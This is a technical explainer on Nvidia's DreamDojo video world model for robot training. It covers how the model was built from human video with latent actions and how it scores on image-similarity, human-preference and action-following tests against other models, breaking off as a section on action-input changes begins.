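# What Nvidia's DreamDojo can do for robot training: its uses and measured performance

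## What DreamDojo is and which robots it was tested on

DreamDojo is an open AI model that takes one image from a robot's camera and a list of motor commands, and generates a short video predicting what the camera will see if the robot carries them out. For example, the video might show a robot hand closing on a pear and either lifting it or failing to. A team from Nvidia and eight universities published the model in February 2026. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang et al., 2026) presents it mainly as a tool for developing robot control programs, since some of the work that now needs a physical robot could be done in the predicted video.

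### Why real robots are slow to train and test

Roboticists call the control program a policy, usually written π(a | o, l). It takes an observation o, usually camera images, and an instruction l in ordinary words, and outputs an action a, which is a list of numbers. For Fourier's GR-1 humanoid robot, the list has 29 numbers covering the joints of both arms, both hands and the waist, according to *MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models. The policy outputs new lists many times a second until the task is over. One such run from start to finish is called a rollout.

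Most current robot policies are neural networks that learn from recordings of a person controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation). Each hour of recording requires an hour of an operator's time and a working robot, and it covers only the objects and rooms available to the laboratory.

Testing also takes a lot of labour. Someone has to lay out the objects, start the policy, watch it, record whether it succeeded and put everything back. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoEval* that comparing OpenVLA, a well-known policy, with its rivals took more than 2,500 rollouts at three institutions and over 100 hours of human labour. Few groups can spare that much. In robot manipulation, researchers typically compare policies on just 20 to 30 real trials, according to *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025). If a policy's true success rate is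 50 percent, the rate measured over 25 trials has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so a score of 35 or 65 percent would not be surprising. Two policies that differ by 10 points are practically indistinguishable with 25 trials each.

Staging some tests also puts the robot and the people around it at risk. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), gives the example of checking whether a policy avoids leaving broken glass on the floor or putting plastic on a stove.

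One solution is to automate tests on real robots. Zhou and colleagues built robot cells in which a second policy resets the scene and an image classifier judges success. They ran about 500 trials in 24 hours with three human interventions. But each cell handles only the tasks it has been set up for. The older solution is a physics simulator, which computes motion from equations. It needs a digital copy of every object, and cloth and liquids remain hard to simulate well. According to the Gemini Robotics Team, making the simulated images look like the real camera's can take months of expert work.

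### What a world model predicts

A world model does the simulator's job with a neural network trained on recordings, so nobody has to build the objects or write the equations. Gao and colleagues define it by a transition formula:

s(t+1) ∼ p( · | s(t), a(t) )

Here s(t) is the state of the world at time t, and a(t) is the robot's action at that time. The expression p( · | s(t), a(t) ) is a probability distribution over the possible next states, and the sign ∼ means that the model draws one of them at random according to those probabilities. If the model is run twice from the same image with the same action, a nudged cup may fall in one run and stay standing in the other.

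In a video world model, the state is an image. Training data is plentiful because any video is a record of states. However, the state leaves out anything the camera doesn't capture, such as the weight of a box or the object behind the robot's hand, so the model has to estimate it.

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes how researchers test a policy in a world model by connecting the two in a loop. The policy receives an image and outputs actions, the world model turns those actions into new frames, and the policy uses the frames to choose its next actions. No physical robot moves, and researchers reset the scene by loading the first image again. The loop's weak point is that errors can grow, because each prediction builds on earlier ones. In the paper's comparisons, the robot's pose drifted and visual faults accumulated over long runs in competing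 video models.

In its full form, DreamDojo takes one image and 12 actions and generates the next 12 frames, which cover a little over a second of robot time at roughly 10 frames a second. For longer rollouts, it uses the last generated frame as the starting image for the next 12. A one-minute rollout of 600 frames therefore takes 50 rounds, and all but the first start from a generated frame.

### How the team made it

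DreamDojo is built on Cosmos-Predict2.5, an existing Nvidia model that continues a video from a starting frame and a text description. Cosmos-Predict2.5 is a diffusion model, which generates video by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. During training, the network receives a real clip x mixed with noise ε and predicts the difference v = ε − x; the loss is the squared distance between its prediction and v. The model works on compressed video, in which each compressed frame represents four ordinary ones.

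Cosmos-Predict2.5 had no input for robot actions, so Gao and colleagues added one. They also added a second loss term, with a weight of 0.1, that penalises errors in how the picture changes from one compressed frame to the next. They then pretrained the model on human video, post-trained it on a particular robot, and distilled it into a faster version.

Robot recordings are scarce, but people handle objects all day, and a cup tips over the same way whether a hand or a gripper pushes it. The team therefore pretrained DreamDojo on 44,711 hours of first-person human video from three sources.

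| Source | Hours | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| In-lab | 55 | Tabletop tasks in the team's own laboratory, with gloves that track the hands |
| EgoDex | 829 | A public set of household manipulation, recorded with Apple Vision Pro headsets |
| DreamDojo-HV | 43,827 | Crowdsourced everyday activity in homes, shops, factories, schools and offices |

The crowdsourced videos made up a smaller share of the pretraining clips than of the total hours. The team drew clips from the three sources in the ratio 1:2:10, so about one clip in 13 came from the laboratory videos, although they make up only roughly a thousandth of the footage.

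Gao and colleagues call this the largest video collection yet used to pretrain a world model, with 15 times the duration of the previous largest. That figure is correct relative to AgiBot-World, a robot dataset of 2,900 hours. Their claim of 2,000 times more scenes is less reliable, because it counts each of the 1.135 million crowdsourced recordings as a separate scene. Elsewhere, the paper gives a little over 9,869 unique scenes, which is still about 17 times as many as in DROID, the most varied robot dataset in their comparison.

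Human videos come without motor commands, but a world model has to learn what actions cause. DreamDojo therefore uses latent actions, each a list of 32 numbers that stands in for the unrecorded action between two consecutive frames. A separate network with 700 million parameters (adjustable numbers) produces them. Its encoder compresses both frames into the 32 numbers, and its decoder has to reconstruct the later frame using only those numbers and the earlier frame.

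The encoder passes the decoder a vector of 32 numbers. The decoder already has the kitchen, the table and the cup from the earlier frame, so the vector only needs to convey what changed, in this case that the hand moved left and the fingers closed. Training for accurate reconstruction pushes that information into the vector. A further penalty, with a weight of one millionth, keeps the vectors close to a standard bell-curve distribution, which limits how much information they can carry.

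Training requires no labels, and the same network works on both people and robots. Gao and colleagues trained it on the three human datasets and their own recordings of four robots. When they searched for frame pairs with similar vectors, they found human and robot hands making the same movement. However, encoding any change between frames helps the reconstruction, including changes caused by the wearer's head movements in first-person video.

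With a latent action attached to every step of every video, the team pretrained DreamDojo in two sizes, 2 billion and 14 billion parameters (2B and 14B). Each model trained for 140,000 steps on 256 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, with 1,024 clips per step, or about 143 million clips of 13 frames. The frames are 640 × 480 pixels and show a single camera's view. Gao and colleagues list the single view as a limitation, because the best current policies rely on several cameras at once.

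After pretraining, DreamDojo responds to latent actions, which no robot produces, so the team post-trains it on a specific robot. They reset the first layer of the action input, feed in the robot's real joint commands, and train the whole network further on recordings of that robot. Jim Fan, one of the project's three leaders, explains in The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training* that pretraining teaches the model what things look like and how they move in general, and post-training teaches it how one robot's body responds to its commands.

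The robot data can be small compared with the human footage. One public set of GR-1 recordings, which *MiraBench* used for its own post-training, holds 22,209 episodes and 6.4 million frames at 20 frames a second. That is about 89 hours, or a five-hundredth of the human footage. Post-training still takes a lot of computing. By default, the team ran it on 128 H100s for 50,000 steps, with 512 clips in each. Later adaptation may need far less. One outside group took Nvidia's finished 2B model for the G1, a Unitree humanoid, and trained it further on 258 episodes of its own. In its notes on *DreamDojo 2B G1 + SONIC (Continued Post-training)*, the group reports that the model adapted within about 1,000 steps, though it had already been trained on that robot.

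The full model removes noise in 35 steps and generates 2.72 frames a second on one H100, which is too slow for anyone to steer in real time. The team therefore used distillation, training a faster model (the student) to imitate the full model (the teacher) in 4 steps. The student generates 10.81 frames a second, with some loss of picture quality.

### Which robot went through which test

Gao and colleagues worked with four robots, and no robot went through every test.

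| Robot | Maker | What Nvidia's team did with it | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR-1 | Fourier | Prediction tests with unseen objects, scenes and actions; tests of the distilled model | 2B and 14B for prediction, 2B for distillation |
| AgiBot | AgiBot | Policy evaluation and model-based planning, both on packing fruit into a bag | 2B |
| G1 | Unitree | Live teleoperation of a virtual robot with a VR controller | 2B |
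| YAM | I2RT | Sample rollouts only, without measurements | Not stated |

The YAM is a pair of arms, although VentureBeat's *Nvidia releases DreamDojo, a robot world model* described all four robots as humanoids. Robocurve's listing for *dreamzero-yam-molmoact2*, a model trained on recordings from the YAM, describes it as "bimanual". Gao and colleagues show sample videos of generated rollouts for each of the four robots on the project page.

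The tests in the table used different robots, which limits how far their results can be combined. The evidence that DreamDojo can handle unfamiliar objects comes from the GR-1, and the evidence that it can score policies comes from the AgiBot robot, on a task the team had recordings of to train on. The team did not test whether DreamDojo can score policies on objects missing from the robot data, which is the ability a developer would most want. None of the three applications used the 14B model, the better of the two at prediction.

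### What Nvidia released

Gao and colleagues announced the paper, dated 6 February 2026, in the project's code repository on 9 February. On 18 February they released the code for pretraining and post-training, all the pretrained and post-trained checkpoints (saved copies of the model) in both sizes, the GR-1 recordings used for post-training, and the evaluation sets. The list did not include the crowdsourced human videos. An outside group can therefore run the model, adapt it to a new robot and repeat the GR-1 tests, but cannot repeat the pretraining on the original data. ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper for 2026. The conference abstract gives the student's speed as 10.93 frames a second, compared with 10.81 in the earlier version.

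The source code is under Apache-2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use and modification. The weights, or trained parameters, are under Nvidia's Open Model License, according to the model card.

It is doubtful that Gao and colleagues went on to release the code for distillation and teleoperation. In early March they still listed both on the repository's front page as items they aimed to release "this month". By May the plan was gone from the page, and they had added nothing to their news list since 18 February. That list does not mention a distilled checkpoint either, so groups that want the real-time version may have to distill the model themselves.

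DreamDojo's published results all use Cosmos-Predict2.5, but Nvidia has moved on to a newer generation of base models. *Cosmos 3* (2026), published in June, describes a family of models that handles language, images, video, sound and actions in one network. In November, Joshi (2026) announced further open models in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*.

### How to read the image scores

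In most of the prediction tests, the team gives the model the first frame of a real robot recording and the robot's recorded actions, then compares the generated video with the original. Three scores measure how closely the two videos match.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares them pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 · log10(MAX² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between matching pixel values. MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, usually 255. The result is in decibels (dB), and higher is better. On one of the GR-1 test sets, Cosmos-Predict2.5 without human video scored 20.58 dB and the 14B DreamDojo scored 21.41 dB. Because the scale is logarithmic, this difference of 0.83 dB corresponds to about 17 percent less squared error. A typical pixel's brightness was off by about 24 steps out of 255 with Cosmos-Predict2.5 and about 22 with DreamDojo,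 a real improvement that a viewer might have to look for.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of the two images by brightness, contrast and pattern. For two patches with mean brightness m₁ and m₂, variances v₁ and v₂, and covariance cov, it is

SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + k₁)(2cov + k₂) / ((m₁² + m₂² + k₁)(v₁ + v₂ + k₂))

where k₁ and k₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for an image is the average over its patches. Identical images score 1, and higher is better.

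LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by running them through a neural network trained to recognise pictures and measuring the distance between the network's internal responses. Its developers weighted those responses to match people's judgements of which images look alike. Identical images score 0, and lower is better here.

These scores average over the whole picture, and most of what a robot's camera films stays still. A pear covering 50 × 50 pixels takes up less than 1 percent of a 640 × 480 frame. So a model can predict the table, wall and arm correctly but show the pear in the bag when the real one rolled away, and still lose almost nothing in PSNR.

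## Predicting objects and scenes the robot data never showed

Gao and colleagues pretrained DreamDojo on human video so that it could predict what happens to objects and in rooms that are missing from the robot data. To test this, the team recorded videos of such objects with the GR-1 humanoid, because the metrics PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare each prediction with a real recording.

### How the team built its test sets

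The DreamDojo team made three robot test sets, In-lab Eval, EgoDex Eval and DreamDojo-HV Eval, one for each human dataset. For each set, they gathered objects as similar as possible to those in the human footage and had the GR-1 robot repeat the interactions. If a person lifted a jug in EgoDex, for example, the GR-1 would lift a similar jug. The GR-1 data used for post-training does not contain these interactions.

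The pretraining videos do show people performing them, though. The sets therefore measure how well what the model learns about an object from videos of people carries over to robot hands. They don't cover objects absent from both the human videos and the robot data, such as a newly designed machine part.

Re-enactment reproduces the objects but not the kitchens and shops around them. To test new scenes, the team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) to edit the backgrounds of samples from EgoDex Eval and DreamDojo-HV Eval so that they resembled typical views in the human videos. This gave two further sets of 25 samples each, EgoDex-novel Eval and DreamDojo-HV-novel Eval. No robot moved through the edited scenes, so the team had no real video to compare the predictions with and asked people to judge them instead.

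On the re-enacted sets, most predictions are 49 frames long. DreamDojo usually predicts 12 frames at a time, so the team restarted it three times, each time from the last frame it had predicted. Counting the starting frame, this gives 1 + 4 × 12 = 49 frames, or just under five seconds of robot time. That is long enough for a reach and a grasp but too short for most household tasks. Errors build up over the restarts, which makes the models easier to tell apart. Each score is typically an average over 100 such predictions.

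### Whether human video helps

To find out what human video contributes, the team prepared the same model in four ways and then gave each version 25,000 steps of post-training on GR-1 data. One version skipped human video and went straight from Cosmos-Predict2.5 to the robot data. The other three first trained for 50,000 steps on the human dataset that matched the test set, and differed only in the actions that came with the video:

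- no actions at all, so that the model simply learned to predict what comes next;
- latent actions;
- the person's real hand movements, as recorded by the gloves (In-lab) or the headset (EgoDex).

The team converted the glove readings into GR-1 joint commands. The table gives PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS in that order.

| Pretraining | In-lab Eval | EgoDex Eval |
|---|---|---|
| No human video | 20.576 / 0.774 / 0.222 | 19.952 / 0.787 / 0.219 |
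| Human video without actions | 20.797 / 0.773 / 0.222 | 19.924 / 0.783 / 0.222 |
| Human video with latent actions | 20.913 / 0.776 / 0.219 | 20.344 / 0.790 / 0.214 |
| Human video with recorded hand actions | 20.960 / 0.773 / 0.219 | 20.474 / 0.795 / 0.211 |

Training on human video with latent actions gave better results than training without human video on all six scores. On EgoDex Eval, it raised PSNR by 0.39 dB, which corresponds to about 9 percent less squared error. Training on the same footage without actions gave a slightly lower PSNR than using no human video. Both versions trained on human video had the same extra 50,000 steps, so longer training alone can't explain the gain. The benefit of latent actions was less clear on In-lab Eval, where human video raised PSNR by 0.22 dB without actions and 0.34 dB with them.

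A plausible reason the actions matter is that they let the model learn what a particular movement does to an object. Without them, a model given a frame of a hand near a cup has to guess whether the hand will close on the cup or pass it by, so it learns what people usually do next.

Latent actions produced 88 percent of the PSNR gain from recorded actions on In-lab Eval and 75 percent on EgoDex Eval. This matters because the crowdsourced videos, 98 percent of the footage, have no recorded hand movements. Software can estimate hand poses from ordinary video, but according to Gao and colleagues it works poorly when the camera moves or something hides the hand, and it doesn't capture the arms or walking.

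All these differences are small, and the team gives no margins of error. An SSIM difference of 0.003 would mean little by itself, but the result is believable because it holds across two test sets and three scores.

### How much the extra footage adds

In another experiment, the team added the human datasets one at a time, again with 50,000 steps of pretraining and 25,000 of post-training. The last two rows of the table show the finished DreamDojo models, which were pretrained for 140,000 steps. Each cell gives the scores on In-lab Eval, EgoDex Eval and DreamDojo-HV Eval, in that order.

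| Model or pretraining data | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5, no human video | 20.576 / 19.952 / 18.274 | 0.774 / 0.787 / 0.754 | 0.222 / 0.219 / 0.236 |
| In-lab | 20.913 / 20.267 / 18.621 | 0.776 / 0.785 / 0.754 | 0.219 / 0.218 / 0.233 |
| In-lab and EgoDex | 20.972 / 20.334 / 18.706 | 0.778 / 0.791 / 0.762 | 0.216 / 0.215 / 0.230 |
| All three datasets | 21.016 / 20.414 / 18.724 | 0.781 / 0.790 / 0.759 | 0.215 / 0.216 / 0.232 |
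| DreamDojo 2B | 21.114 / 20.411 / 18.813 | 0.774 / 0.775 / 0.747 | 0.222 / 0.226 / 0.238 |
| DreamDojo 14B | 21.413 / 20.525 / 18.924 | 0.788 / 0.787 / 0.751 | 0.208 / 0.213 / 0.228 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that more human data consistently improves performance, and PSNR did rise with every dataset they added. Most of the gain came from the smallest dataset, the 55 hours of In-lab video, which accounts for 68 to 77 percent of the PSNR gain from all three datasets together. Adding the 43,827 crowdsourced hours raised PSNR by only 0.04 dB on In-lab Eval, 0.08 dB on EgoDex Eval and 0.02 dB on DreamDojo-HV Eval.

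The most surprising result is on DreamDojo-HV Eval, which the team built to mirror the crowdsourced videos. PSNR barely changed there, and SSIM and LPIPS got slightly worse, even though those videos should have helped most on this set if familiarity with particular objects were what mattered.

The In-lab row supports the same conclusion. The In-lab videos show only one laboratory and 35 skills, yet training on them raised PSNR on DreamDojo-HV Eval by 0.35 dB. The model is very unlikely to have learned most of the evaluation set's objects from these videos. It more likely learned something general, such as how things move when a hand pushes them or how to use an action input. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

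It may also understate the value of the crowdsourced videos. The team sampled equally from each dataset, so a third of the clips came from the crowdsourced collection, compared with 10 in 13 for the finished models. Pretraining was also about a third as long. A model trained on more of the footage might have gained more from it.

### The finished models against the baseline

The results for the finished 2B model don't clearly support this. Its PSNR is about 0.1 dB higher than the shorter run's on two of the same three datasets and practically unchanged on EgoDex Eval, but its SSIM and LPIPS are worse on all three.

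Compared with Cosmos-Predict2.5 without human video, the 2B model gains about half a decibel of PSNR on each set, which means 10 to 12 percent less squared error. Human video doesn't improve the 2B model's SSIM or LPIPS, which match the baseline on In-lab Eval and are slightly worse on EgoDex Eval and DreamDojo-HV Eval.

Blur could explain why PSNR improves while SSIM and LPIPS get worse. When the position of a cup's edge is uncertain, smearing the edge over several pixels lowers the average squared error, which PSNR is based on, but makes the picture look worse. This is only a guess, because Gao and colleagues do not discuss the disagreement between the scores.

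The 14B model does better, with a PSNR 0.57 to 0.84 dB above the baseline's and a better LPIPS on all three sets. Its SSIM is higher on In-lab Eval, equal on EgoDex Eval and slightly lower on DreamDojo-HV Eval.

Two details of the set-up make it hard to credit these gains to human video alone. One is that the finished models may have had more post-training than the baseline, which had 25,000 steps. Gao and colleagues do not say how many steps the finished models in this comparison had, but their default is 50,000, and the GR-1 checkpoints tested in *MiraBench* come from step 50,000. If the table describes those checkpoints, they had twice as much training on robot data as the baseline.

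The models may also differ in size. Cosmos-Predict2.5 comes in 2B and 14B versions too, and the team doesn't state which one was the baseline. If the baseline was the 2B version, the 14B DreamDojo model's lead reflects both human video and seven times as many parameters. The experiments with 50,000 pretraining steps are better evidence on the effect of human video because the team changed one thing at a time.

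The image scores show that training on human video makes DreamDojo's short predictions with unfamiliar objects somewhat more accurate, with the clearest benefit in PSNR. This is a more modest result than Gao and colleagues suggest in their summary for the ICML conference, where they call the model's generalisation across objects and environments "unprecedented".

The benefit of human-video pretraining survives distillation. The team distilled one student from a teacher with this pretraining and another from a teacher without it. The first student did better on all three metrics on all three evaluation sets, with PSNR higher by 0.43 dB on In-lab Eval, 0.19 dB on EgoDex Eval and 0.33 dB on DreamDojo-HV Eval. But distillation can lower PSNR by more than human-video pretraining raises it. On EgoDex Eval, the first student reached 19.31 dB, below the 19.95 dB of the baseline that had neither human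 video nor distillation.

### What twelve volunteers preferred

For the scenes with edited backgrounds, the team showed 12 volunteers pairs of predicted videos on a web page, in random order, and asked them to judge each pair on two questions. The 50 samples came from the two novel sets. All the models had 30,000 steps of post-training, so unequal training on robot data does not skew the comparison.

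For physics, the team asked evaluators to judge whether objects persisted, kept their shape and moved only when something touched them. For action following, evaluators were asked to compare the robot's pose with a reference video and could call a tie. The reference was presumably the original recording with its unedited background, since no real video of the edited scene exists.

| Comparison | Preferred for physics | Preferred for action following |
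|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B over Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 62.50% | 63.45% |
| DreamDojo 14B over Cosmos-Predict2.5 | 73.50% | 72.55% |
| DreamDojo 14B over DreamDojo 2B | 72.50% | 65.53% |

The 14B model's lead over the baseline is too large to be a sampling accident. The 2B model's lead is less certain. Fifty scenes is a small sample, however many people judge them. If the volunteers had agreed on every scene, the standard error on 62.5 percent would be about 7 points, putting the result just under two standard errors from an even split. Since people disagree, the real uncertainty is probably smaller, but Gao and colleagues report neither a margin of error nor how they counted ties.

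Both DreamDojo models were trained on the same human video, so the larger 14B model's advantage over the smaller one must come mainly from its size. For physics, that advantage is almost as big as the 14B model's lead over Cosmos-Predict2.5. A developer choosing a model for unfamiliar scenes might gain as much from the larger version as from the human video.

These percentages measure which of two videos volunteers preferred. A figure of 73.5 percent means they usually preferred DreamDojo's, though both videos may have been wrong. People easily notice a cup that melts into the table or a box that slides before anyone touches it, but they are much less able to tell whether a heavy box would have slipped from the robot's fingers. The study is good evidence that DreamDojo makes fewer visible mistakes in new surroundings, but it doesn't measure how often its predictions match what would happen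 to a real robot.

### Newer models on the same test sets

DreamDojo no longer has the best scores on its own test sets. In October 2026, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnWorld-Latent*, presented a world model from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and reported these results after post-training, again as PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS:

| Test set | DreamDojo 14B | RynnWorld-Latent |
|---|---|---|
| In-lab Eval | 21.41 / 0.79 / 0.21 | 21.42 / 0.82 / 0.20 |
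| EgoDex Eval | 20.53 / 0.79 / 0.21 | 20.89 / 0.81 / 0.19 |
| DreamDojo-HV Eval | 18.92 / 0.75 / 0.23 | 19.22 / 0.79 / 0.21 |

DreamDojo and RynnWorld-Latent are level in PSNR on In-lab Eval. RynnWorld-Latent is ahead by 0.3 to 0.4 dB on the other two sets, and it has better SSIM and LPIPS on all three. Zhao and colleagues copied DreamDojo's scores from the published results instead of rerunning the model, so small differences in how each team prepared the images could explain the narrowest gaps.

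RynnWorld-Latent achieved a similar result with much less video. It was pretrained on about 6,190 hours, a seventh of DreamDojo's total, and only a fifth of that is human video. The rest comes from real and simulated robots. Like DreamDojo, it uses latent actions, but each has 608 numbers instead of 32. Of those 608, 32 are reserved for camera movement, such as when the person wearing the camera turns their head.

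The improvement cannot be credited to the latent actions, however, because RynnWorld-Latent also starts from Cosmos3-Edge, a member of Nvidia's newer Cosmos 3 family, and trains on clips of 33 to 81 frames, while DreamDojo uses 13. Zhao and colleagues say they are comparing complete systems. The comparison does show that a model can reach DreamDojo's scores without 44,000 hours of human video.

Zhao and colleagues' own experiments support the general approach. Without latent-action pretraining, RynnWorld-Latent's PSNR fell by 0.54 dB on the Marvin-WUJI, a two-armed robot with dexterous hands, and by 0.65 dB on the Astribot-S1, which has grippers and a wheeled base. SSIM and LPIPS also got worse on both robots. The losses are close to what DreamDojo's 2B model gained on the GR-1. But the tests used held-out recordings of tasks the model had trained on, so the benefit of pretraining may not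 come from better handling of unfamiliar objects.

### Changed objects and scenes on other robots

Scores for the whole picture are a weak test of what happens to an object, and *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) also found that high PSNR can accompany wrong robot motion. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a benchmark that focuses on the robot and the objects it handles. It covers seven world models, including DreamDojo 2B. The researchers come from AgiBot, Nvidia, Princeton and two other universities, and they include Shenyuan Gao, one of DreamDojo's two first authors, so the test is not fully independent.

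The robot tasks are picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Duan and colleagues recorded 100 episodes on AgiBot's G2 robot and 75 on the YAM arms, which did not pour water. Each episode lasts about two minutes and contains several attempts, roughly 40 percent of them failures. They also recorded 60 shorter episodes in which a policy controlled the G2. The world model receives the first image and the recorded actions, and must predict the rest of the video.

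Before the test, the team further adapted DreamDojo's AgiBot checkpoint. For the G2, they used 30 hours of new recordings of the same four tasks. The G2 test episodes included fruit of new colours and sizes, other containers and drawers, unfamiliar tablecloths and different lighting. For the YAM, the team trained on a public dataset whose scenes and movements differ much more from those in the test.

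Three scores, each from 0 to 100, go into the overall result:

- **Outcome:** GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, checks statements about the frame at the end of each attempt, such as whether the banana is on the table.
- **Position:** software matches the arm and the objects in the predicted and real frames and measures how far apart they are. An error of up to 30 pixels costs nothing, and one of 150 pixels or more scores zero.
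- **Appearance:** image comparisons cover only the areas where the arm and the objects should be.

When 119 people chose between two predictions, their choices agreed with the benchmark's scores in 88 to 93 percent of cases. The table gives the average of the three scores for the five models the team tested on robots. The team tested the other two models only on videos of human hands.

| Model | G2, first 30 s | G2, full episode | YAM, first 30 s | YAM, full episode | G2 under a policy |
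|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 54.0 | 26.6 | 59.2 | 37.8 | 42.8 |
| DreamDojo 2B | 50.6 | 27.1 | 53.8 | 32.0 | 44.6 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 48.6 | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 52.1 | 40.8 | 48.7 |

DreamDojo ranks in the middle of the field for the first 30 seconds and fourth of five over full episodes. GE-Sim 2.0, also a 2B model, is far ahead on the G2. One likely reason is that it receives each arm's planned movement as a drawing in the camera image, so it doesn't have to infer from joint commands where the gripper will go. It also uses four earlier frames as memory, whereas DreamDojo uses only the last one. GE-Sim 2.0 was also previously trained on the AgiBot G1, a close relative of the G2, and its lead over the next-best model shrinks from 20 points on the G2 to 7 on the YAM. Duan and colleagues did not vary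 these features separately, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

DreamDojo's best result is for appearance, where it comes second to GE-Sim 2.0 on both robots in the first 30 seconds, scoring 44.4 on the G2 and 45.8 on the YAM. This fits the idea that human video helps a model draw objects well. But the benchmark doesn't include a version of DreamDojo trained without human video, and it doesn't score new and familiar objects separately, so the idea remains untested. Duan and colleagues also did not test the 14B model.

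Its outcome score for the first 30 seconds on the G2 is 53.3, which is less impressive than it may sound. The statements used to score a fruit-picking scene cover every fruit whose position is clear, including those the robot never touched, so a prediction in which nothing moved would still get some of the statements right.

DreamDojo's predictions drift away from the real scene over longer periods. Its position score on the G2 drops from 54.0 in the first 30 seconds to 18.1 over the full episode. Since the full-episode score includes those 30 seconds, the remaining minute and a half must average only about 6. A two-minute prediction takes about 100 rounds, and the GR-1 tests ran only four, so they could not have shown this decline.

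Every model predicted the arms more accurately than the objects. Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the position of the G2's arm and 45.4 for the objects, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. When a policy controlled the robot, GE-Sim 2.0 and other models did worst at picking fruit. Duan and colleagues suggest that small objects require more precision than the models have so far.

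## Whether the predicted robot moves as commanded

Testing a policy in a world model works only if the predicted robot makes the movements the policy commands. Suppose a policy sends the hand 5 cm to the left of a cup, but the predicted video shows the hand closing on the cup. The test would then count a missed grasp as a success. Researchers call the match between commands and predicted movement "action following". A video can look flawless even when the robot in it doesn't move as commanded.

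### Why a realistic video can show the wrong movement

A model can often predict what happens next from the starting image alone. If the image shows a gripper above a pear, and the gripper picks up the pear in nearly all similar training videos, the model can predict a realistic grasp without using the commands. Training does not correct this, because the recorded robot did pick up the pear.

Recordings of expert demonstrations contribute to the problem, because a skilled operator reaching for a pear seldom pats it, stops halfway or misses. Gao and colleagues give this as one reason earlier robot video models are often "unresponsive to counterfactual actions", meaning actions that robot training data normally lacks. In one *MiraBench* example, the recorded robot fails to lift a milk carton but the predicted robot lifts it, an error known as optimism bias.

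Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put the argument in mathematical form in *World Models Dream of Success*. Suppose the situation x always determines the action a in the training data, so that a = π(x) for some function π. For any model f(x, a) that uses both, we can define a second model h(x) = f(x, π(x)) that uses only the situation. The two make identical predictions on every training example, so they have the same training loss. They differ only when the action is something other than π(x), which happens when a new policy takes over.

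The proof shows that a model can fit such data while ignoring the actions, but not that any trained network does so, and Xu and colleagues did not test DreamDojo. Even a very varied dataset meets the proof's condition of one action per image, because no two camera images are exactly alike. In practice, it matters whether similar images come with different actions. Gao and colleagues therefore expected human video to help, since people do many different things with the same cup.

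Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, measured how much the training data matters. They used RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, where they could execute any action sequence and record the true result. Their 1,750 test sequences, from 50 tasks, consist of expert demonstrations, slightly altered versions of them, demonstrations replayed from a different starting scene, actions from trained policies, and movements drawn from everything the robot can physically do. Software estimated the position and angle of both grippers in each predicted video and measured how far they strayed from the true path. Videos with visual faults, such as a broken or missing arm, received a fixed penalty.

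All six models trained only on expert demonstrations, including DreamDojo, did worse on non-expert actions, where their error, penalties included, was 0.022 to 0.048 metres higher. The team also trained each model for the same 40,000 updates on data that included non-expert actions. DreamDojo's error over the whole test fell by about a quarter, from 0.0313 to 0.0237 metres, and the other five models improved too. The added data contained the same kinds of actions as the test, so the gain might be smaller for other movements. Even so, the result is good evidence that training only on expert data causes much of the problem.

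DreamDojo had the lowest error of the six with either kind of training data. However, it beat Cosmos-Predict2.5 because it produced fewer broken videos. Without the penalty for broken videos, Cosmos-Predict2.5 followed the true gripper path slightly more closely, with an error of 0.0190 against DreamDojo's 0.0210 after expert-only training.

### Patting a toy and missing an object

Gao and colleagues built a test set, Counterfactual Eval, for unusual movements. They recorded the GR-1 humanoid doing things that current robot datasets don't contain, such as patting a toy or reaching towards an object and missing it. They scored the predictions the same way as on the other GR-1 sets.

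| Model | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5, no human video | 20.472 | 0.802 | 0.190 |
| All three human datasets, 50,000 steps of pretraining | 20.852 | 0.799 | 0.188 |
| DreamDojo 2B | 20.907 | 0.787 | 0.192 |
| DreamDojo 14B | 21.087 | 0.793 | 0.185 |

The 14B model's PSNR is 0.62 dB higher than the baseline's, which means about 13 percent less squared error, but its SSIM is lower. The 2B model's PSNR is 0.44 dB higher than the baseline's, but it does worse on the other two scores. In the shorter runs, the 55 hours of In-lab video account for about three quarters of the PSNR gain here, and for most of the benefit on the sets with unfamiliar objects.

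Gao and colleagues conclude that more varied human data improves control over unusual actions. The scores only weakly support this, because they are calculated over the whole image. A model that draws the toy more accurately will score better even if the hand's movement is no closer to the commands. The volunteers' preference for the 14B model on action following is more direct evidence, but the scenes they judged had new backgrounds and were not chosen for unusual movements.

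The fast distilled model retains little of the gain. Human-video pretraining raised its PSNR on Counterfactual Eval by only 0.11 dB, while SSIM fell from 0.758 to 0.746 and LPIPS got slightly worse.

### Three changes to how the model handles actions

Gao and colleagues added an action input to Cosmos-Predict2.5 and had to choose which numbers to feed in and where. They made two changes to the input and one to the training loss.

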